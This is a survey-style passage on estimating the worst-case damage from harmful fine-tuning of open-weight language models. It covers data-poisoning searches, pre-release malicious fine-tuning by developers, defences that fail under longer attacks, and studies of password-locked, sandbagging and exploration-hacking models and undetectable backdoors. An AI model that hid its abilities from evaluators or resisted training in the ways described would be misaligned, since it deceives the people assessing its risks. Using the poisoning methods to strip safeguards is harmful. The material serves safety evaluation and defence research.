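A metagradient avoids the assumption that training has converged. It is the derivative of the final damage with respect to the importance of each example, taken through every step of training:

gᵢ = ∂J(A(θ₀, w)) / ∂wᵢ

Training is a long sequence of arithmetic operations, so a computer can apply the chain rule backwards through it, from the damage score to the first batch. The resulting gradient accounts for the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the order of the examples.

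Computing metagradients takes a lot of memory because the backward pass needs the intermediate states of training in reverse order. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that the naive method would need terabytes even for a toy digit-recognition task. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and reruns parts of training to recover the others. For T steps, it stores on the order of k log_k T states and runs training 1 + log_k T times, where the user chooses k. With 1,024 steps and k = 4, it stores about 20 states and runs training six times, plus the backward pass. They report computing exact metagradients for models with billions of weights.

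Even an exact derivative can be useless for searching. With standard training routines, the metagradients were often infinite, because the final result changes so jaggedly with the data that the slope at one point is little help in predicting results at nearby points. Engstrom and colleagues had to alter the training routine, for instance by scaling down the network's final output, until the results varied smoothly enough for the metagradients to guide the search.

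They then used the method as an attack, though on an image classifier. They took 1,000 of its 40,000 training images and repeatedly adjusted the pixels in the direction that raised the classifier's error. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered it by less than one percentage point, so it would have greatly underestimated the worst case. When they used the same poisoned images in an ordinary, unsmoothed training routine, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, so most of the attack's effect carried over.

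Text is harder to search this way because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot change by a small amount. For language models, Engstrom and colleagues instead adjusted how often each of 270,679 existing examples appeared in the data. They were trying to raise the scores of Gemma-2B, a two-billion-weight model, on two tests. They beat an established gradient-scoring method on both, but their search showed signs of overfitting to the handful of questions that guided it. A search for damage could overfit in the same way, finding data that break a model on a few harmful prompts but not on others.

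Metagradients can also predict the effect of removing data. The MAGIC method computes g once, with every example included, and estimates the result for any subset by adding up the entries of g for the examples left out. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that these predictions are nearly perfect. However, they rely on a linear approximation around the full dataset, and an attacker who keeps only 100 of 50,000 examples is using a subset very different from the full dataset.

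### How well do the scores find damaging data?

Gradient scores gave the first clear evidence that a harmless-looking collection can contain a small subset that is much more damaging. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) removed openly harmful items from Alpaca and Dolly and ranked the remaining examples in two ways. Gradient matching, a form of the one-step rule, ranks examples higher when their gradients resemble those of ten harmful answers and differ from those of refusals to the same requests. Representation matching compares the model's internal activity at the end of each example with its activity on harmful examples.

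They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 top-ranked examples and measured attack success as the share of 520 harmful requests that got an answer with the worst rating. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0%.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples from representation matching | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 examples from gradient matching | 66.5% | 53.3% |
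| The whole collection | 34.6% | 44.8% |

A hundred openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so on Alpaca both methods found ordinary data that did about as much damage. But the rankings were fragile. When He and colleagues left out the comparison with refusals, the 100 lowest-ranked Dolly examples gave 47.9% and the 100 highest-ranked gave only 4.9%, so a developer who used that version to filter out the highest-ranked examples would have removed the safer data.

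A score can find damaging examples without using any information about harm. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter!*, looked for outliers by taking the dot product of each example's gradient with itself, which is large when the example would move the model a long way in any direction. More than 90% of the examples this picked had extremely short answers, and models trained on them gave short, unhelpful replies. After adding a term that favours longer answers, they tested 100 selected examples on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a harm scale from 1 to 5. Their Alpaca selection scored 3.47, against 3.52 for He and colleagues' method and 1.13 for random examples. On Dolly the figures were 3.71, 3.40 and 1.21. The score does somewhat surprisingly well, perhaps because much of the damage to this model came from moving its weights far from where safety training had left them, whatever the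 direction.

Llama 2 is an old model, and these results may not carry over to newer ones. In the tests by Wang and colleagues described earlier, ordinary examples chosen for their similarity to harmful data scored only 1.04 to 1.59 on three newer models. The results in *DataShield* (2026) are more worrying for Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Its method scores each example by how far the example shifts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with compliance. In most settings, the 1,000 highest-scoring examples produced higher attack success than those chosen by rival methods.

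Similar scores exist for emergent misalignment. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice. To score a training example with prompt x and answer y, they compute

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where v is the persona vector, a is the model's internal activity and y′ is the answer the model would have given by itself. The score is high when the training answer is much more malicious, in this sense, than the model's own. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show that one can derive this formula from an influence function by ignoring the curvature and some of the differences between prompts. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions.

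Kowal and colleagues compared the methods by building datasets that were half benign and half misaligned, removing the examples each method ranked highest, and retraining. The persona-vector score performed about as well as influence functions in many settings. A slower hybrid, which measures influence on the persona vector instead of on particular answers, did best on all four datasets they used with Qwen2.5-7B.

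In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether some harmful examples are worse than others. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed this rate. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. They repeated each experiment with 12 random seeds, so these differences are probably real.

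A smaller dataset did more damage than the larger one that contained it, and one selection of 5% of the examples produced a rate of up to 60%. In the worst case, an attacker limited to at most 5,900 examples would therefore use only some of them. Adding up the examples' scores predicts this only if some of the bad advice has a negative score.

Harmful content was a poor predictor of which examples did the damage. Removing the fifth of examples that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference. The influence scores worked best on the model that produced them and only partly transferred to others, so an attacker cannot count on finding the worst dataset for one model by searching on a model that takes less compute.

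Defenders use the same scores to remove data, and they can now do so for large datasets. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) drop the curvature term and compute gradients only for the network's last four blocks. Their method can process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3, a large fine-tuning collection, that most resembled unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated prompt attack, and the method beat He and colleagues' version.

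Detection is still unreliable for narrow data. Reddy and colleagues scored matched examples of secure and insecure code. In a random pair, the insecure example scored higher 86.5% of the time on a Mistral model but only 60.4% on a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing on either. Hu and colleagues report better results from filtering mixtures of useful and harmful data, with attack success below 6% after fine-tuning. They explicitly exclude hidden triggers that the safety test would miss.

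All these experiments compare one selection method with another or with random choice, because nobody knows what the true worst dataset is and so the selected data can't be compared with it. A later section discusses how far short of the worst case such searches can fall.

### The same machinery for choosing safe data

The bilevel problem does not depend on the attacker's goal. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, use it to protect a model by solving

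minimise L_safe(θ*(w)) over w, where θ*(w) minimises Σ wᵢ L(θ; zᵢ) over θ

L_safe is the fine-tuned model's loss on a trusted set of safe answers. The solution gives high importance to examples that leave the model good at producing safe answers. If the set contained harmful answers instead, the same mathematics would describe a search for damaging data.

Shen and colleagues avoid second derivatives by training two copies of the model side by side, one on the weighted fine-tuning data alone and the other on both that data and the safe answers. If the second copy fits a fine-tuning example much worse than the first does, the example probably conflicts with safety, and the algorithm lowers its weight. A version that needs less compute drops the first copy by assuming that a large enough model could fit every example almost perfectly.

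Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Merlinite-7B had win rates 8.5% and 9.7% higher after training on the data SEAL ranked highest than after training on a random selection. A provider of hosted fine-tuning could use SEAL on customers' uploads, since the provider controls the training and has its own safe data.

An algorithm that provably solved the bilevel problem for damage would find W exactly, at least for the stand-in measure and the pool of examples it searched. Existing theory is far from providing one. In *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove that a gradient method gets close to the best possible selection in finite time, but only for a single-layer transformer and assuming that some setting of its weights fits all the data perfectly. For larger models, the known guarantees are for points where the search stops improving, which may be far from the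 optimum.

### Searching over training settings

The damage also depends on the training procedure, which is much easier to search because a fine-tuning run has only a handful of settings. Hossain and colleagues searched these settings systematically in TamperBench. They tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine attacks: six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, two kinds of benign fine-tuning, and one attack that manipulates the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing its weights.

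They ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack. An optimisation program used the results of earlier trials to choose the learning rate, number of steps, prompt format and a few other settings for the next ones. The representation attack needed too much compute to search this way, so they ran it with settings from earlier work. Every fine-tuning attack used a fixed set of 1,350 examples.

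The researchers kept only those of the 40 trials that met the utility constraint, meaning the model's MMLU-Pro score fell by no more than 10% of its original value. They then reported the highest StrongREJECT score among those trials. Qwen3-8B began with an MMLU-Pro accuracy of 59%, so an attack had to leave it with at least about 53% to qualify. This excluded the run described earlier that reduced its accuracy to 18%.

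The constraint is rough because Hossain and colleagues measured accuracy on 560 questions, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points, so chance could push a borderline model over the limit. Loosening the limit from 10% to 20% raised the harm scores, especially for two of the smaller Qwen3 models. The search also optimised only for harm, and the researchers applied the limit afterwards, so some of the 40 trials produced models they had to discard. A search with the limit built in might find more harmful models.

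Even so, the worst attack on each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 out of 1. The worst attacks on models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no added defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90. On 14 of the 21 models, the most effective attack combined harmful examples with wording typical of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and these attacks averaged 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning scored almost as high, at 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with low-rank adaptation.

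Fine-tuning on passages from books, with no harmful examples, also weakened safeguards, though much less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after the two benign attacks and 0.85 after the malicious ones. The benign figure comes from the most harmful of many settings, so an ordinary user with sensible settings would probably do less damage.

Larger models were no safer in a smaller set of tests, with 30 trials per attack and only 64 harmful examples. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 after low-rank harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B in the main tests. The gap between the Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights, mentioned earlier, was twice as large, at 0.10. Some very small models scored lower because their harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. They refused about as often as larger models after the attack, so their lower scores reflect weaker ability rather than stronger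 safeguards.

The defences mostly failed. Of the five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR lowered the worst score the most, from 0.88 to 0.76, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro before any attack was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. CRL kept its accuracy, but its worst score was 0.87. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful.

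TamperBench keeps the dataset fixed and varies the training, while the data-scoring studies mostly do the reverse. The worst case for an open-weights model is the maximum over both data and training, and a side experiment suggests that varying the data too would have increased the damage TamperBench found. When Hossain and colleagues gave a low-rank attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 3,000 harmful examples instead of 64, its best score rose from about 0.63 to about 0.70, with a similar loss of accuracy. They only enlarged the dataset and did not search for the most damaging examples.

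## What did developers find when they fine-tuned their own models for harm before release?

TamperBench and the data-scoring studies mostly measured whether a model would comply with harmful requests. A developer about to publish a model's weights also needs to know whether someone could train the model to be good at something dangerous. OpenAI tested this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues used malicious fine-tuning to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with existing models.

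### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Developers of earlier open-weight models estimated possible harms by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates don't account for fine-tuning, so before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the larger one, gpt-oss-120b (about 117 billion weights), to be harmful.

The researchers assumed an attacker who can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. The attacker also understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and can collect specialised data. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used the training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, which probably made them stronger than most real attackers.

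A seven-figure budget distinguishes this attacker from a developer less than it seems to. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training run for the larger model at 2.1 million hours on H100 graphics processors, which would cost $4.2 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. Expertise, data and the cost of failed experiments probably separate the two more than the price of the final run does.

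OpenAI judges severe risks under its Preparedness Framework, which has a threshold called High. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

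The framework also covers AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues did no malicious fine-tuning for it because the model was far from the High level and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

### Removing the refusals

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. After they slightly adjusted the training settings, the model refused close to 0% of these requests and kept its ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so it would probably have met a utility constraint like the one in TamperBench.

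This would not surprise anyone familiar with the earlier attacks, and it costs far less than a million dollars. The remaining question was how capable the model could become.

Wallace and colleagues also reported results for this anti-refusal version separately from those for the versions they trained further. This helps distinguish harmful ability the model already had from ability the extra training added.

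### Why the biology scores rose

For biology, the researchers continued the reinforcement learning, giving the model a web browser and a mixture of public and in-house biology data. They also trained it to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, where early tests had shown it furthest behind human experts. Some of the data took more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have, so the results probably overstate what a novice could achieve alone.

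Scores rose substantially on many of the tests, most of all on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about 0% on these because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline of roughly 20%. Much of that gain must come from the model no longer refusing rather than from new knowledge.

Laboratory work was harder for the models. In one test, they had to correct an error in a published procedure, given a description of the procedure and its failed result. OpenAI reports that every model it tested, including the fine-tuned gpt-oss, scored below the median expert's 42%. Another test uses procedures that scientists wrote from their own laboratory experience and that do not appear online. All the models also scored below this test's human benchmark of 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

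Whether a model counts as better than experts can depend on the human benchmark. On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge (the kind people usually pick up by working in a field), every model beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%, but none beat the 80% obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

The researchers mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other in-house biology tests. The researchers had used a near-final version of gpt-oss. In the model card, which covers the release version, o3 scores higher on tacit knowledge as well.

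SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing. In a wider assessment that included manual attempts to misuse the model, SecureBio rated the fine-tuned gpt-oss below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

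The study also gives some evidence about the effect of filtering training data. OpenAI had removed hazardous material before pre-training and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues expected this to make gpt-oss worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After they gave both models the same anti-refusal training, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict.

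They suggest that an attacker might therefore not gain much quickly by pre-training gpt-oss on more biology. I would not put much weight on this, and neither should a developer, because halving a dataset still leaves the model plenty to learn from.

Wallace and colleagues themselves list restoring the filtered documents as something that might have raised the scores.

### Why the cybersecurity scores hardly moved

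The cybersecurity training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model had to break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden string. The researchers gave the model a terminal with standard security tools and a browser, and blocked websites that contained solutions. They kept a set of professional-level challenges out of training for the final test.

Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. According to the model card, the trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3. The researchers also used five cyber ranges, emulated networks where the model has to chain several steps into a complete attack. Every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts succeeded with hints, but OpenAI writes in the model card that no model solved any scenario even then.

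Most of the improvement in biology had come from removing refusals and adding the browser, and neither helped in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time.

In most of the failures, the model misjudged time limits, made errors using its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early, which had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general tasks of this kind, so a few hundred more challenges were unlikely to fix these weaknesses.

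Wallace and colleagues tried other ways to raise the scores. They trained the model to imitate successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and they had it propose several next steps and pick the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or brought the model up to o3's level.

An attacker could also simply try again. To estimate how far repetition would help, the researchers fitted a curve for the share of challenges solved at least once in k attempts:

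S(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how independent repeated attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are fully independent, and a 10% chance of success on each gives a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. If α is 0.5, ten attempts are equivalent to about three independent ones, and the chance falls to 28%.

The developers estimated from the fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. The model card describes only 16 attempts per challenge, so this may be a long extrapolation. A well-funded attacker might be able to afford hundreds of attempts when searching open-source code for flaws in private, but that many attempts would be much riskier against a live system, where the owner might notice.

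### How close did the study come to the worst case?

The paper's stated aim is to understand the "ceiling" for misuse, and the model card refers to "upper-bound capabilities". In the same card, OpenAI notes that its capture-the-flag results are probably lower bounds, because better tools or methods could raise them. "Lower bounds" is the correct description of both these results and the biology results.

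In terms of the formula for W, the researchers used a very strong training procedure on a few datasets that experts had put together by judgement, without searching systematically for the most damaging data. They acknowledge that their datasets were small and had gaps. The cybersecurity data covered cryptography puzzles well but contained no real, previously unknown vulnerabilities.

They also used simple tools. Earlier work had improved results by dividing a task among several AI agents, and specialised security software might also have helped. The extra methods they did try failed, which is evidence that no easy gain was available to them in 2025. It is weaker evidence that an attacker with different data or newer tools would find none.

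The test scores are also an imperfect measure of actual damage, because most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps where an attacker might get stuck, such as correcting a laboratory procedure. Even the true maximum score would leave some uncertainty about how much the model could help with a real attack.

The comparison with rival open models was uneven, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but only used jailbreak prompts to get past the refusals of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. This probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, so the finding that the lead was small is more convincing. It also means that the study provides little evidence of how dangerous the rivals could become. However, the researchers note that gpt-oss might be easier to fine-tune or run than the rivals, which test scores would miss.

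### From the scores to a release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after fine-tuning with the company's best training methods. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

The comparison with o3 made this conclusion easier to defend. If o3 was below High and the fine-tuned model was generally no better, the fine-tuned model was probably below High too. This reasoning works only for a fairly weak open model. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed system, as High in biology, so a result close to ChatGPT Agent's would not have supported the same conclusion.

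OpenAI's answer to its second question depended partly on timing. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the tests. OpenAI concluded that these newer models were capable enough that gpt-oss would not significantly raise the level of open models in biology. The same fine-tuned model might have looked like a larger advance a few months earlier. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small advances like this could bring open models to High capability without any one release appearing to matter much.

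Three outside reviewers examined the method: SecureBio, the AI evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training, and had a one-hour session with the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

Some of the changes affected the attack itself. OpenAI added training data on correcting laboratory procedures and created the test based on unpublished procedures. It declined a request to use a best-of-several method in every evaluation, because it expected little further gain. That may have been a reasonable use of time, but it means OpenAI only partly explored a known way to raise the lower bound.

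### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026 and the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal evaluations, outside testing by four organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to elicit worst-case capabilities.

Few details of that last study have been published. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions "refusal-suppressed variants", which the company used to estimate the model's underlying ability in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), which covers the smaller model, has the same wording. Neither card gives the training method, the budget or the variants' scores.

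Thinking Machines Lab's description of its work on Inkling matches the anti-refusal half of OpenAI's study. The lab has not described training Inkling to be better at dangerous tasks. The biology results for gpt-oss suggest that removing refusals can reveal a lot, but those results also depended on training with a browser. A test without that step could underestimate what a determined attacker would achieve.

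The safety figures the card does give are for the released model, so they are of little use for judging the worst case. For example, Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT (on this card, a high score means the model resists harmful requests).

Thinking Machines Lab based its release decision mainly on whether Inkling's weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It considered a finding that the model did not advance dangerous capabilities important but not enough, so it also looked at whether Inkling might make existing capabilities easier to use. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. Without scores, outsiders cannot check how close the decision was.

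Hardware requirements are one reason to consider ease of use separately. Gpt-oss-120b can run on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while even the compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes. This memory requirement would deter some attackers who want to train Inkling themselves. But Thinking Machines Lab also offers Inkling on Tinker, its hosted fine-tuning service, where customers don't need their own hardware and the company can monitor them.

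We should not assume that OpenAI's reassuring cybersecurity result for gpt-oss also applies to Inkling. Their developers report that gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% and Inkling 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The test setups may differ, but if weak general ability limited gpt-oss in 2025, it may not limit a newer model.

### How the two assessments compare

| | gpt-oss-120b | Inkling |
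|---|---|---|
| Assumed computing budget | Seven figures in dollars | No figure given |
| Described training | Removing refusals, then training for dangerous capability | Removing refusals |
| Domains | Biology and cybersecurity | CBRN weapons and cybersecurity |
| Main baselines | o3, three open-weight models and human experts | Existing open-weight models |
| Decision rule | Below High, with no significant advance in open models' biological capability | No material risk beyond existing open-weight models |
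| Outside involvement | Three reviewers of the method; SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model | FAR.AI tested CBRN and cybersecurity; three other organisations tested other risks |
| Published evidence | Scores and an outline of the training | A conclusion without scores for the altered models |

OpenAI's rule is partly absolute, because a model that reached High would fail it no matter how dangerous other models were. The rule for Inkling is mainly relative, so it becomes easier to meet as other developers release stronger models. A later section discusses whether added risk is the right standard.

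Thinking Machines Lab has since changed the order of its releases. Its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on 5 November that the new model would start on Tinker with closed weights. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety testing was complete. This leaves it time to act on a bad result before the weights are public.

It is less clear how widely other developers use malicious fine-tuning. Developers can also keep their strongest model closed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of a model with 816 billion weights in October. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary for security and performance reasons.

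Open models are also catching up with the closed ones that developers might use as baselines. Amazon (2026) released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December and reported that it solved 65.4% of the tasks in an internal software test, against 55.3% for GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model of the previous generation. OpenAI argued that a closed model already judged to be below a danger threshold was at least as capable as gpt-oss. Developers of models as strong as Ergo may find it harder to make this argument.

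Amazon's general policy is to apply safeguards when evaluations show that one of its frontier models has crossed a "Critical Capability Threshold", for instance in helping people develop CBRN weapons. For open-weight models, the protection such a policy offers depends on which version the developer evaluates, because a model could be below the threshold on release and above it after someone else fine-tunes it.

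## How far can a search fall short of the true worst case?

OpenAI tried several ways to raise gpt-oss's cybersecurity scores, and none helped much. The scores alone can't show whether the model was already near the limit of its ability or the researchers missed a method that would have worked. To find out how often searches miss something, researchers have hidden abilities in models and then checked whether evaluators could recover them.

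### Recovering an ability that someone hid

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned these models without the password and compared the results with the models' scores when given the password.

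Recovery usually took very little data. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from.

Poor demonstrations were a bigger obstacle than scarce ones. When a weaker model wrote the demonstrations, the locked model stayed below its true ability no matter how many it was trained on. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade answers, recovered most of the coding ability. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

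*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the test adversarial. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed their true ability by underperforming on certain tests. A blue team had to identify those two. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. After another 80 person-hours, in which it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

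Training was much better at removing the underperformance than at identifying it. A single correct demonstration restored full performance in both models on the task demonstrated. For one of them, the researchers established this only after the game, because the blue team had run out of time to set up training on tasks that use tools. Training also raised one harmless model's score by 10 percentage points, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

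The second underperforming model, Oak, did badly on purpose only on a set of hacking challenges. The password raised its score on them by 13 points, but training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. So even in a test built to have a known answer, the score with the password was below the highest the model could reach.

Oak also shows how a search can fail. Training it on other tasks did not raise its hacking score, so an evaluator without a demonstration of the right task would have missed the hidden ability. Training both models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help either, and most scores fell. Earlier studies had more success with this method, often using training data closer to the tests. The result matters for Inkling because its developer describes only training to stop refusals.

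### When reinforcement learning has nothing to reward

OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss better at biology. This method can fail if a model never tries the behaviour that would earn a reward. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) studies models that avoid such behaviour strategically.

In one common algorithm, the model writes N answers to each question, and training compares each answer's reward Rᵢ with those of the rest of the group:

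advantage = (Rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If every answer gets the same reward, the numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. With 16 independent attempts, a model that answers correctly 10% of the time has an 81% chance of getting at least one right, but at 0.1% the chance is 1.6%. A model that keeps its success rate low enough can therefore go through a long training run almost unchanged.

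In their closest imitation of OpenAI's biology test, Jang and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a search tool and trained it to search vaguely whenever a tag marked the question as part of an evaluation. When they then rewarded it for correct answers, its accuracy rose on untagged questions and fell on tagged ones.

Whether reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy depended more on how the model underperformed than on how reliably it did so. On biology questions without the search tool, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 25% to over 50% for a version that aimed for any wrong answer. It did not raise accuracy for a version whose rule was to choose the shortest option, even when that version followed the rule only 80% of the time.

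Supervised fine-tuning worked where reinforcement learning had failed. Ten steps of training on correct examples raised accuracy on the tagged biology questions from 80% to 98%. On a coding test, a strongly locked model recovered in about 100 steps of training on demonstrations from a smaller model.

This doesn't mean that gpt-oss resisted its training. Jang and colleagues had to build resistance into their models, and a separate AI monitor could detect it. They also found that current frontier models sometimes reason about holding back when they know enough about their training, but seem less inclined to act on it. Still, a developer that uses only reinforcement learning should treat a flat score as weak evidence. Adding supervised training would help if the developer can get correct demonstrations of the dangerous task, which it may lack.

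Tests that plant abilities behind a password probably overestimate how well searches work. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without being trained to. Greenblatt and colleagues say their test covers only abilities that a prompt could reveal. An attacker's dataset can also teach a model new abilities, and no password test measures how many of those a search would miss.

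### Safeguards under independent testing

Published claims of tamper resistance offer another way to check how far a search can fall short, because later researchers have attacked the same safeguards harder. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and reported that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

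In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, and found that small changes to the original test set-ups could make both much less effective. Zloczower and colleagues list the random seed, the training software, the prompt template and the fine-tuning data among the details that mattered, and changing any of these doesn't require a cleverer attacker.

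Casper and colleagues see the same pattern across the field. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while independent teams find that the best defences last only several hundred training steps. The size of the gap is unclear because one figure counts examples and the other counts steps. At eight examples per step, 2,400 examples would be 300 steps, which could agree with the independent findings, but 10,000 examples would be 1,250 steps, which probably could not. Hossain and colleagues give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than the original wording supports.

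Zloczower and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting damage against the length of training. They applied six defences to four models and trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, three times over, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT's 0-to-1 scale. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model scored 0.528.

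They suggest that this is because each of the 15 defences they surveyed protects a model only against a limited kind of attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack, and training for long enough goes beyond what the defence covers.

One defence, VAA, kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. But the defended model was much less capable to begin with, scoring 0.425 on a set of general tests against 0.664 for the undefended model. The attack also stopped after three passes through the data, so the effect of a longer attack is unknown.

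Researchers should record damage throughout training, because an attacker would keep the most harmful checkpoint, which may not be the last. With VAA on Qwen3-8B at the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 as the model lost much of its general ability.

Besides longer training, a test can also leave out attacks that involve no fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used such attacks to get past defences against fine-tuning. For a Llama model protected by the SEAM defence, the share of HarmBench requests that got a harmful answer rose from 1% to 93%.

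### Behaviour that nobody thought to test

A longer search over datasets can't correct a damage measure that misses the damage. Suppose J_test scores a model on the prompts the evaluator chose, and J_all gives its worst score on any prompt. For every dataset D,

J_test(A(θ₀, D)) ≤ J_all(A(θ₀, D))

so the worst case measured with J_test can be far below the one measured with J_all. Trying more datasets brings the evaluator closer to the first number and does nothing to close the gap between the two. Behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger falls into this gap, as the earlier poisoning experiments illustrated.

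Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that finding a backdoor's trigger by testing inputs can be computationally infeasible. In their setting, a dishonest party trains a classifier and adds a hidden check that changes the output if the input contains a valid digital signature. With the secret key, the attacker can alter any input slightly so that it carries a signature. Without the key, finding an input on which the backdoored and clean classifiers disagree would in effect mean forging a signature.

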